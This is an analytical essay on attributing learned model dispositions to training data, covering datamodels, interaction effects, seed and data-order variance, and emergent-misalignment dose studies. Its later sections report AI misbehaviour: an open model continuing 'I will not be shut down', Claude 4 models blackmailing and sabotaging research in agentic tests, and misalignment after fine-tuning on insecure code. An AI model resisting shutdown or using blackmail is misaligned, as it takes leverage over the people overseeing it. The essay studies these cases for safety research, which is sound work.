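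In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images for each test image, choosing them by rules such as similarity to the test image or a high score rather than at random. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs. These removals often took out many similar images, so they should have exposed strong redundancy if it were common. But even the largest removal took out only 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

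Ilyas and colleagues do not claim the sums would work for every subset. They also calculated scores from subsets of other sizes, such as a tenth or three-quarters of the data, and found that each set of scores predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others. If effects were exactly additive, subset size would make no difference to the scores apart from estimation error.

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write the outcome table as a sum of terms for single items, pairs, triples and so on, as in the interaction expansion used earlier to derive the Shapley value. They choose terms that are uncorrelated across random subsets, so the average squared error of the best sum equals the total squared size of all the terms with two or more items.

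This total can be estimated without calculating a score for every item. Experimenters train networks on pairs of subsets that overlap to different degrees and multiply the two results. If ρ measures the overlap, from 0 for unrelated subsets to 1 for identical ones, the average product is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

where Bₖ is the total squared size of the terms with k items. As the overlap shrinks, the contribution of larger interactions disappears faster, so the shape of the curve reveals how much of the outcome comes from interactions.

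Saunshi and colleagues estimated that interactions made up less than a tenth of the total for almost half of 1,000 test examples. The sums worked best when the networks were confidently right or confidently wrong, and much worse when the networks were close to changing their answer. However, the total includes B₀, which is the same for every subset. If nearly every network classifies a test example confidently, interactions can therefore be a small share of the total even when they cause most of the small differences between networks. In the honesty example, interactions account for 27% of the variation between the eight subsets but only 17% of the total including B₀.

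### Rates and log-odds

These two studies measured the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the most likely wrong answer. A learned value is usually measured as a rate, which cannot go above 1. Saunshi and colleagues show that the choice of measure can determine whether the effects of training examples add up.

Suppose a model needs at least six of 11 related documents in its training data to get an answer right, and each random subset of the data includes each document with a probability of 0.9. Any one document matters only if exactly five of the other ten are present, which happens in about 0.15% of cases. The 11 individual effects add up to about 0.016, but removing all the documents lowers the chance of a right answer from almost 1 to 0. The effect of the group is therefore about 60 times the sum of the individual effects. Saunshi and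 colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

If the change from wrong to right is gradual, the probability p of the right answer can follow an S-shaped curve in which each added document raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. The documents' effects then add up exactly when measured in log-odds, though not when measured in probability.

A document's share of the credit can depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering honestly are −4, and one document, X, adds 2 while another, Y, adds 4. The honesty rate is 0.02 with neither document, 0.12 with X, 0.50 with Y and 0.88 with both. On the log-odds scale, X contributes exactly a third of the change. On the rate scale, X raises the rate by 0.10 without Y and by 0.38 with it, and its Shapley share, which is based on the average of those two increases,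 is 28%.

Two investigators with the same outcome table could report different shares because they chose different scales. One could argue that log-odds are the natural scale because the effects add up there. The other could use the rate at which the model lies, because that is what people who use the model care about. The fact that effects add up on one scale therefore settles the dispute only for people who agree to use that scale.

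### Predictors that allow interactions

If interactions matter, a predictor that can represent them should do better than a sum. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, tried this with language models during fine-tuning. They wanted to predict the loss on a test example after every training step, using the formula

Lₜ = αₜLₜ₋₁ + βₜ.

Here Lₜ is the loss after step t, and αₜ and βₜ depend on which examples the model processes at that step. A method that assumes additivity keeps αₜ at 1. An example with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0 halves the loss, so it has a smaller effect if it comes later, as in the toy model with an essay and a case history.

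Their predictor doubled the rank correlation with the actual final losses and reduced the squared error by 75% compared with earlier attribution methods. This is good evidence that a fixed score for each example leaves out something important. But the predictor also learned from records of previous training runs, so the multiplication may not explain the whole improvement. The choice of scale also matters, since an example that halves the loss always subtracts the same amount from the logarithm of the loss.

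Zhang and colleagues used a kernel model, a more flexible method that predicts the result for a new subset from the results for subsets with similar members. The table compares its linear datamodeling scores with those of the best-fitting sums.

| Task | Sum | Kernel model |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders, small transformer | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic formula with remainders, small transformer | 0.44 | 0.52 |
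| Sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips, Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot control, reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel model did better every time, but the advantage was small for robot control and sentiment. For addition, its score had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. The two Qwen3-8B tests varied the examples in a prompt, without any training, so they provide little evidence about training data. Even the kernel model left much of the variation unexplained in most tasks, and these scores do not show whether the rest came from noise or more complicated interactions.

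The same training data can also have nearly additive effects under one training method and interact strongly under another. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary training on another version of the quadratic task, the curvature of the loss kept increasing, and the score of the best sum eventually fell to 0.01. The score stayed roughly constant when they used two training methods that limit curvature.

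Tailor and colleagues' attribution method accounts for redundancy among training examples. One version builds a set of influential examples one at a time, each time adding the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the model's output. Once the set contains an essay, a near copy of that essay reduces the uncertainty very little, so it gets a low score.

This version assumes diminishing returns, so the presence of other examples never increases an example's contribution. The assumption suits the essays and the case histories, which can replace each other, but not the essays and the dialogues, which work only together. The method also ignores the training labels when it calculates uncertainty. It can identify data that made the output more certain, but its score for a single example does not show whether that example pushed the model towards or away from honesty.

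### Scores for language models in pre-training

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested attribution during pre-training. They trained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights on up to 18 billion tokens, or pieces of text. For each model size, they used 256 subsets of the data and measured the loss on 500 test examples. Their own method had the highest linear datamodeling scores of those they compared, but these were only 0.16 to 0.18. The method's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.40 for a smaller model that they fine-tuned on four sets of instructions.

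These scores do not show that pre-training data interact strongly. STRIDE calculates its scores from small adjustments to a finished model's internal activity, not from retrained models. It learns adjustments that imitate the effect of training on each subset, then divides each subset's effect among its members. It assumes that the members' effects add up, and it penalises adjustments that do not fit this assumption. A low score could therefore mean that the assumption is wrong, the imitation is inaccurate, or the training runs were noisy. Dagli and colleagues say that additivity holds well in ordinary training but may fail when a model memorises text or when the data change greatly.

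Low scores are also a reason to be cautious about individual results. Dagli and colleagues gave a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, a prompt about humans trying to shut it down, and it continued with "I will not be shut down". Their method ranked advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown as the most influential text. The shared word might explain the ranking, so the result is weak evidence about where any general resistance to being shut down would come from.

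### What random subsets miss

The more redundant a lesson is, the less often random subsets leave out all the examples that teach it. In the honesty example, if each random subset includes each group with a probability of 0.9 instead of one half, the best-fitting sum gives A and B scores of 0.072 each and C a score of 0.792. Its predictions correlate with the results at 0.96, which is better than before. But it predicts that removing A and B from the full dataset would lower the honesty rate by 0.144, when the real fall is 0.8. Only one subset in a hundred lacks both groups, so this mistake hardly affects the correlation.

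The problem gets worse with more copies. If 20 documents teach the same lesson and each subset contains a random half of the data, only about one subset in a million leaves out all 20. Even if we drew 300,000 subsets, all of them would probably contain at least one of the 20 documents.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, tested this problem directly. They trained small transformers to follow chains of additions, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. There were 24 groups of training data. Some taught the same step and could replace one another, while groups that taught different steps were useful together. In an idealised version of such a task, the model succeeds if it has at least one source for every step. For the honesty example, the corresponding formula is

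v = 0.8 × [1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)] × C.

The expression in square brackets is 1 if at least one of A and B is present. Multiplying out the formula gives the same three interactions as before, but this version is shorter and its structure is clearer. Adding more substitutes would create larger and larger interactions without making the formula much more complicated. Heidari and colleagues use predictors called tensor networks to look for compact formulas of this kind.

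They compared several predictors after training on 1,024 of the roughly 17 million possible subsets. They measured each predictor's error on new subsets and then in predicting what would happen if they removed every source of one necessary step. The two columns use different units, and lower is better in both.

| Predictor | Error on new subsets | Error on removing a whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.669 | 2.741 |
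| Sum plus pairs | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Sum plus pairs and triples | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Sparse selection of these terms | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel model | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Tensor network (best version) | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The sparse predictor had less than half the sum's error on new subsets, but more than twice the sum's error when a whole lesson was missing. So a predictor can do well on ordinary subsets and still do badly on the kind of removal that matters most for a redundant value. The tensor network did best on both tests, though Heidari and colleagues had designed the task to contain the structure it is built to detect.

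In less artificial tasks, interactions mattered less. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the sum of the items' separate effects explained about 58% of the variation between new subsets, and a single tensor network explained about 67%. A predictor that allowed only pairs of items to interact did no better than the sum. On a news classification task, the tensor networks had only a small advantage, and simpler predictors often did better with other numbers of training subsets.

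Most of these experiments measured success or loss on particular questions, not a disposition across many situations. If two documents are substitutes in some situations and useful only together in others, averaging over situations may cancel their interactions. But if they are substitutes almost everywhere, as the essays and the case histories are, the redundancy will remain in the average. So the effects of training examples on a broad disposition may not add up, even if their effects on individual predictions do.

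### Doses of bad training data

Emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence about dispositions. This is when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as incorrect medical advice or code with security flaws, starts to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Experimenters can vary the proportion of bad data and measure how the model's general behaviour changes.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with varying fractions of incorrect examples. When only 10% of the data were incorrect, the quality and safety of the model's answers fell sharply compared with the original model. The paper puts the danger zone at 10–25% incorrect data and calls models "catastrophically unreliable" once less than half of the data are correct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that the amount of broad misalignment depended on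 the fraction of incorrect data.

If each bad example added the same amount of harm, a tenth of the data would do only about a tenth of the damage, so we would not expect a large effect at 10%. But such an effect does not establish a threshold, because it can also build up gradually. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar documents, the first 100 produce 63% of the final strength without any sudden jump. To find a threshold, experimenters would need to test many small amounts of bad data and show that the harm stayed near zero over some range, then rose steeply. The 10–25% range is better understood as a practical warning about how much bad data a developer can tolerate.

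If the dataset stays the same size, raising the fraction of bad examples also removes good ones, so the damage could come from the added bad examples, the loss of good ones, or both.

Good and bad data interact. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Those examples could not have had the same effect on a model with no misalignment to suppress. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-14B was trained alternately on bad and good data, misalignment rose sharply as soon as the model trained on bad data and fell soon after it returned to good data. The paper suggests that the phenomenon may be brittle and depend on the distribution of the data, so a dose-response curve from one dataset may not apply to another.

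The proportion of bad data may be too crude a measure of the dose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used training data attribution to find which examples cause emergent misalignment, and concluded that dividing data into benign and malign is "overly simplistic". If some pieces of bad advice have much more influence than others, two datasets that are each 10% bad advice could have very different effects.

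An experimenter could test for an interaction between two groups of data, G and H, with four kinds of training run: one with both groups, one with each group alone and one with neither. The interaction is

v(G and H) − v(G) − v(H) + v(neither).

If the effects are additive, the result is 0. The calculation combines four estimated rates, so it is noisier than any one of them. With 30 responses per model and rates near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.15, which is too large for most interactions to be detected. With 1,000 responses per model, it falls to about 0.03, but collecting more responses does not reduce differences between training runs.

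## How much the seed and the order of the data matter

The honesty example leaves out the seed. Different seeds can give different models, so the effect of the dialogues in one run may differ from the average effect of such dialogues.

### Ten seeds with and without the dialogues

Suppose the developer trains ten models on A, B and C with ten different seeds, then trains ten more without C, using the same seeds. As before, a model counts as honest if its rate is at least 0.4. Six of the models trained with C are honest, but only one of those trained without it is. The model the developer actually uses was trained with the one seed that produces an honest model both with and without C.

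| Number of seeds | Trained with C | Trained without C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the developer's model) | Honest | Honest |
| 5 | Honest | Not honest |
| 4 | Not honest | Not honest |

The dialogues raise the chance of honesty from 0.1 to 0.6, an average effect of 0.5. But they made no difference to the developer's model, which would have been honest without them. Someone who defines a cause as whatever produces an effect might still call the dialogues a cause, because they may have produced the model's honesty in that run.

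The effects in all the individual runs determine the average effect, but the average doesn't determine the effects in individual runs. Suppose instead that five seeds give an honest model only with C and the other five only without it. The chance of honesty is 0.5 either way, so the average effect is 0, even though the dialogues changed the result of every run. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point about prediction. A method that perfectly predicted each model could also predict the average, but the reverse is not true.

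Ten seeds are also a small sample. If the dialogues had no effect and seven of 20 unrelated runs were honest anyway, chance would split those seven at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

### What "the same seed without C" means

The table assumes that each seed has one result without C. But if the developer deletes the dialogues from the training file, the number generator shuffles a shorter list, so the same seed can produce a different order. If the software packs documents together, as it did for van der Wal and colleagues, deleting one would shift the boundaries of later sequences even if the remaining documents kept their order.

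Giving the dialogues zero weight avoids both problems. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the leave-one-out effect this way, removing an example from the step that used it and keeping all later batches the same.

If a batch contained only dialogues, the developer would still have to choose between skipping that step and carrying it out with no data. These differ because many training programs use momentum, a running average of earlier updates that would move the weights even during an empty step. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a review of how training depends on its own history, gives the half-life of such an average as log(0.5)/log(β), where β is the fraction retained at each step. The half-life is about seven steps if β is 0.9 and nearly 700 if β is 0.999.

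Each of these procedures has a definite result, so specifying one makes "the same seed without C" well defined, just as choosing a baseline makes an effect well defined. Whether the choice of procedure matters in practice depends on how sensitive training is to small changes.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this sensitivity. They paused training, made two copies of the network and slightly changed the weights of one. They trained both copies on identical batches, with all other random choices fixed. When they made the change early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. One of their measures of divergence was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A high barrier means the networks have reached different solutions, even if they perform equally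 well.

This sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. It was also orders of magnitude lower in pre-trained networks, although it varied between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Two reasonable ways of removing the same documents could therefore produce quite different networks if the documents came near the start of pre-training, but this is less likely in fine-tuning. However, Kwok and colleagues did not measure learned values, and networks with different weights can have the same honesty rate.

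Training twice with the same data and seed may not produce the same model. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that common software includes operations whose results vary slightly from one execution to the next. Before attributing a difference to the dialogues, an experimenter should check that two runs with the same data and seed give the same model.

### How the effect of one example compares with the noise

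Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much leave-one-out effects vary between runs. Their two datasets, 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, were small enough that they could retrain without each image in turn. For each dataset, they trained ten networks on all the images and ten more for each image they removed, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether removing an image changed the loss on a test image by more than the noise would explain.

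The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of a training image and a test image, for a small two-layer network. A low p-value means that noise alone would rarely produce such a large effect, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

| What differed between the ten runs | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Composition of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

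On the digits, most effects were clear when the runs shared starting weights, but not when those weights differed. The type of network also mattered. With shared starting weights, the average p-value rose to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, although the two had similar numbers of trainable weights.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people should trust attribution only where an example has a consistent influence despite the noise, which is sensible advice for someone who wants a general explanation. They found few such pairs of training and test images, though most of their experiments had some. The other images may still have had a definite effect in a particular run. Nguyen and colleagues trained matched networks from the same starting weights, with and without an image, but they calculated the noise from every combination of a network with the image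 and a network without it. High p-values therefore show that the effect of one image was small compared with the differences between runs, not that it was unclear within a matched pair of networks.

Matching runs can make the estimated effect of C much more precise. Suppose honesty rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer trains ten models with C and ten without. If all the seeds are different, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.045. If the developer uses the same ten seeds for both groups and the matched results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to about 0.014. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend matched comparisons of this kind. The advantage disappears if removing C makes the matched runs diverge so far that their results are no longer correlated.

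The effect of removing a whole group of documents may also be far larger than the noise.

### Predicting one model

Ilyas and Engstrom use a simple formula to explain why attribution methods have trouble with random training. Let f be the result of a training run on some selection of data, and let f̂ be a prediction made from the data alone. The average squared error over seeds is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f),

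where E is the average and Var is the variance. A better method can reduce the first term to zero by predicting the average result. It can't reduce the second, because the data are the same for every seed. If an honest model counts as 1 and any other model as 0, the best prediction for the ten models trained with C is 0.6, and the remaining error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The MAGIC method removes the second term by fixing every random choice. It then uses the same principle as unrolled differentiation to calculate exactly how a very small change in each example's weight would affect the result.

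For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the paper's method predicted the losses after random deletions of 1% of the training data, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. Part of this gap may arise because, according to the paper, earlier methods predict what a new model would do on average, while its test was about one model.

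The predictions became less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed. The method also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training programs do not meet this condition. One solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot measure the influence of data used in those steps. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that this helps because training is most sensitive in its early steps.

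MAGIC is strong evidence that facts about single runs can be predictable as well as definite, at least when only a small, random part of the data is removed. Removing all the dialogues is a much larger change, so the most reliable way to find out how the developer's model would have turned out without them is to retrain it without them, using the same seed.

### Predicting the spread of results

Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the opposite approach and treat the variation between runs as part of what needs explaining. They define the distributional influence of a training example as

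Δ(results with the example ‖ results without it),

where each side is the whole distribution of results over seeds, and Δ is some measure of how much the two distributions differ. They give three options for Δ, which have these values for the dialogues in the ten-seed case:

- The difference between the averages is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
- The increase in variance after removal is 0.09 − 0.24 = −0.15, so the results are less varied without the dialogues.
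- The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the results to turn one distribution into the other, is √0.5, or about 0.71.

The choice of Δ can change which example seems most important. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' small regression problem, the example with the greatest influence by Wasserstein distance mainly affected the spread of predictions, while a different example had the greatest effect on the average. They also used their method to predict which images of handwritten digits would affect the variance a lot but the average very little, and retraining without those images confirmed the prediction.

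The same could happen with a learned value. Suppose every run trained without certain documents has an honesty rate of 0.5, while half the runs trained with them have a rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.9. On average the documents have no effect on the rate, but a developer who trains only one model would want to know about them.

Even the complete distributions do not show how the dialogues affected each run. If five seeds produce an honest model only with the dialogues and the other five only without them, half the models are honest either way. The two distributions are then identical, and the distributional influence is 0 by any of the three measures, although the dialogues changed every model.

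### The order of the data

The order of the data can matter even if the data and the starting weights are the same. In the toy model, an essay moves the single weight halfway to 1 and a typical document moves it halfway to 0.2. If the essay comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.35. If the typical document comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.55. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis call such updates non-commuting, and suggest testing for them by swapping two short blocks of data and comparing the resulting models. They report that there is still no standard way to measure how much training history matters in general.

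An example's position in training can also change how much it matters. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of each batch while training a model with 410 million weights on 1% of the Pile. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and gradually rose again towards the end. Their estimates rely on approximations, but another experiment supports them. Choosing better batches only during the two periods of high influence, which together made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement.

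Order can affect what a network learns to do in unfamiliar situations, which is closer to a learned value. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on image models that started from the same pre-trained weights, so only the batches differed between seeds. For the two versions that generalised best, most of each version's five seeds did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but two seeds of one version and one of the other did much worse on all three.

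The agreement between the three sets makes it less likely that the difference came from the choice of test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar check for classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.42%, some of which scored above 95%. If some seeds really produce better classifiers, the classifiers that do well on one half of the test images should also do better than average on the other half. The same check would work for honesty with two separate sets of scenarios.

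Some differences in order are not random. In *An Emergent Mirage*, models switched rapidly between misaligned and aligned behaviour depending on which kind of data they had just processed. They still went through repeated cycles after the researchers evened out the datasets while keeping the meaning of the examples. When a developer deliberately puts safety training last, an average over all possible orders would include many the developer would never use.

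### Learned dispositions in repeated runs

Van der Wal and colleagues' 50 pre-training runs were mostly stable. Only two had unusual accuracy for their size. Both were models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. But models with similar accuracy often chose different answers to individual questions, so average accuracy can be much more repeatable than the answers behind it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models trained with different seeds typically reached about 0.5 by the end of training.

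Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias. In models of every size, a strong preference for male words appeared at about the time the models learned grammatical gender. The bias scores varied considerably between seeds, but the researchers think this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the results may not apply to the models that companies release.

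Experiments on dispositions learned in fine-tuning have usually used only a few seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, used three and combined their results by averaging or majority vote. Three seeds can reveal large variation but can easily miss it. If a value appears in 60% of runs, it will appear in all three about 22% of the time and in none about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides any disagreement between seeds.

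The most direct comparison of seeds concerns emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each model. Another language model scored 720 responses from each trained model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code, for the five models that showed a statistically significant difference with at least one seed. An asterisk marks a significant result.

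| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the first two models and inconsistent in the other three. That description probably exaggerates the role of the seed, because all ten differences are in the same direction and the nonsignificant result of 0.99 is almost the same as the significant results of 1.00 and 1.02. The seed clearly affects the size of the measured difference, but these results do not show that it determines whether there is any misalignment at all.

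The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. In training runs of about 40 steps, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 for one seed of Qwen3-235B and at step 12 for the other. If the developer had stopped between those steps, one model would have been measurably misaligned and the other would not, despite the same amount of training on the same data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less sign of different outcomes when they varied the learning schedule, which controls the size of the steps during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned in general. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they sampled more responses, so much of the apparent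 variation was probably measurement noise. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and it varied the schedule rather than the seed. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about differences between runs when they are measured on small samples of responses.

Large surveys often leave this variation out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and 13 datasets with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, because using more seeds would have cost too much. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates do not include all the variation between training runs. If one dataset produces slightly more deception than another in such a survey, the difference could be due to the seed.

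### Whether only the distribution has a cause

Some of these results might suggest that training data cause only the distribution of models, not the properties of any one model. Nguyen and colleagues trust only effects that are consistent across runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom call the variation between seeds "fundamentally *unattributable* to data". The sensitivity of training also supports this view. We can learn little about the dialogues from the answer for one seed if that answer changes when the developer skips an empty step instead of carrying it out.

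But the data and the seed together determine each result, so the variation is unattributable only in the sense that the data alone cannot explain why two seeds gave different results. In the five runs where honesty appeared only with the dialogues, the seed helped make honesty possible, but removing the dialogues would still have eliminated it. Ilyas and Engstrom themselves fix the seed so that they can attribute one model's behaviour to its data.

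The distribution also depends on people's choices, because someone has to decide what varies. Suppose the ten seeds combine five sets of starting weights with two orders of the data. With the developer's starting weights, the model is honest in one order and not in the other, whether or not it learned from the dialogues. The dialogues then have an average effect of 0.5 over all ten seeds, but no effect over the two that share those starting weights. The distribution over those two seeds is the relevant one for a developer who always fine-tunes the same base model. This choice can matter a lot. In Nguyen and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, the effects of single images were mostly clear when models shared starting weights and mostly unclear when they didn't.

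Both facts therefore exist, and they answer different questions. A developer deciding whether to use the dialogues in the next model needs to know their average effect, and perhaps the spread, because nobody knows in advance which seed will turn out well. Someone investigating why the present model is honest needs to know what would have happened in that run without the dialogues. In the ten-seed case, the dialogues make honesty much more likely, but this model would have been honest without them.

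The answer about one run is most useful when it doesn't depend on small details. An investigator can check this by removing the dialogues in several reasonable ways, such as giving them zero weight or skipping their steps, and retraining with the same seed each time. If the model is honest every time, its honesty didn't depend on the dialogues in any sense that matters for the investigation. If the results differ, each is still definite, but whether this model needed the dialogues depends on how they are removed.

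## What investigators found when they traced particular dispositions

Retraining a commercial model without certain data usually costs too much, so investigators have relied on training records, experiments with related models, and small open models they can afford to retrain.

### The goblins

OpenAI investigated a verbal habit rather than a value, so its occurrences were easy to count. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4, the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as a response without that personality.

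These figures show where the habit appeared, but not what caused it. When users chose the personality, the model received written instructions to be playful, and OpenAI accepts that these instructions are part of the explanation. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

The records of reinforcement learning are better evidence. OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The subject of the task can't explain the difference, because both outputs were for the same task. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general rather than goblins in particular, but training would have reinforced the word either way.

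This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them. That is plausible, but the mentions would also have grown in parallel if some other part of training had encouraged them regardless of the instructions.

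The habit then got into the training data for later models. OpenAI used some of its models' outputs as fine-tuning examples, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. These examples may have been the most direct source of its habit, and the reward may have been a cause of the examples. By Lewis's rule about chains, the reward would then be a cause of GPT-5.5's habit, provided that the examples would have contained fewer goblins without the reward.

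The audit supports a claim about production, because it identifies a reward that pushed the model towards the habit during actual training. It is weaker evidence of dependence, that is, that the habit needed this reward. OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, so we don't know how often that model would still have mentioned goblins. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so even if the next model never mentioned goblins, we wouldn't know which change was responsible. OpenAI describes the reward as one of many small incentives, but it also writes of a root cause.

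### The blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models:

1. Training meant to make the models helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The models had generalised badly from other training, such as training for technical skills.
3. Safety training had not covered situations of this kind, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training.

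Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. Most of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test put it in charge of an email account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model behaves worse when it is detached from the character that safety training gave it. But safety training could have tied good behaviour to the name Claude regardless of where the bad behaviour came from.

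Their case against the first two explanations is that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of the new safety data. But the runs they describe used only tasks that target harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Such runs cannot show whether training for technical skills had made Claude 4 worse.

The comparison models in their experiments with stories provide stronger support. These models had been pre-trained and then lightly fine-tuned on general chat transcripts, without the full training of a released model, and they still misbehaved. This suggests that pre-training was nearly sufficient for the behaviour. But some of the transcripts used in these experiments came from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, so they may have passed on a little of what earlier models had learned there.

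Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by adding training data. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

### Why a cure does not identify the source

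The added documents caused the fall from 65% to 19%. To find the effect of science fiction about evil AIs, we would have to compare the actual model with one that had never learned from it. The table gives two possible histories. The first two rows use the rates that Kutasov and colleagues measured, and the last row is invented.

| Training | Blackmail rate if fiction about AIs was the source | Blackmail rate if stories about desperate people were the source |
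|---|---|---|
| Original data | 65% | 65% |
| Original data plus documents about good AIs | 19% | 19% |
| Original data without fiction about AIs | 10% | 65% |

Only the first two rows come from the experiment, and they are the same in both histories. In the second history, the model learned blackmail from stories about people who would do anything to keep their jobs, and the new documents taught it that an AI should behave better than those people.

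The same investigation found several other cures, which makes it harder to infer the source of the blackmail from any one of them. Training on 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations like the tests reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked just as well. Adding descriptions of unused tools to safety training also helped. If each cure identified a source, the blackmail would have had at least four sources, including a lack of tool descriptions.

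The fixes give some evidence about the cause. If the model blackmailed people because of what it expected AIs to do, changing those expectations should reduce blackmail, and it did. This makes the explanation more likely, but it doesn't show whether the expectations came from fiction about evil AIs, news reports, research papers or stories about people.

Kutasov and colleagues hedge their claim about science fiction, and they only "hypothesize" that a model reverts to its pre-training when safety training has gaps. They also admit that they do not know why some of their methods work, and that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have been enough.

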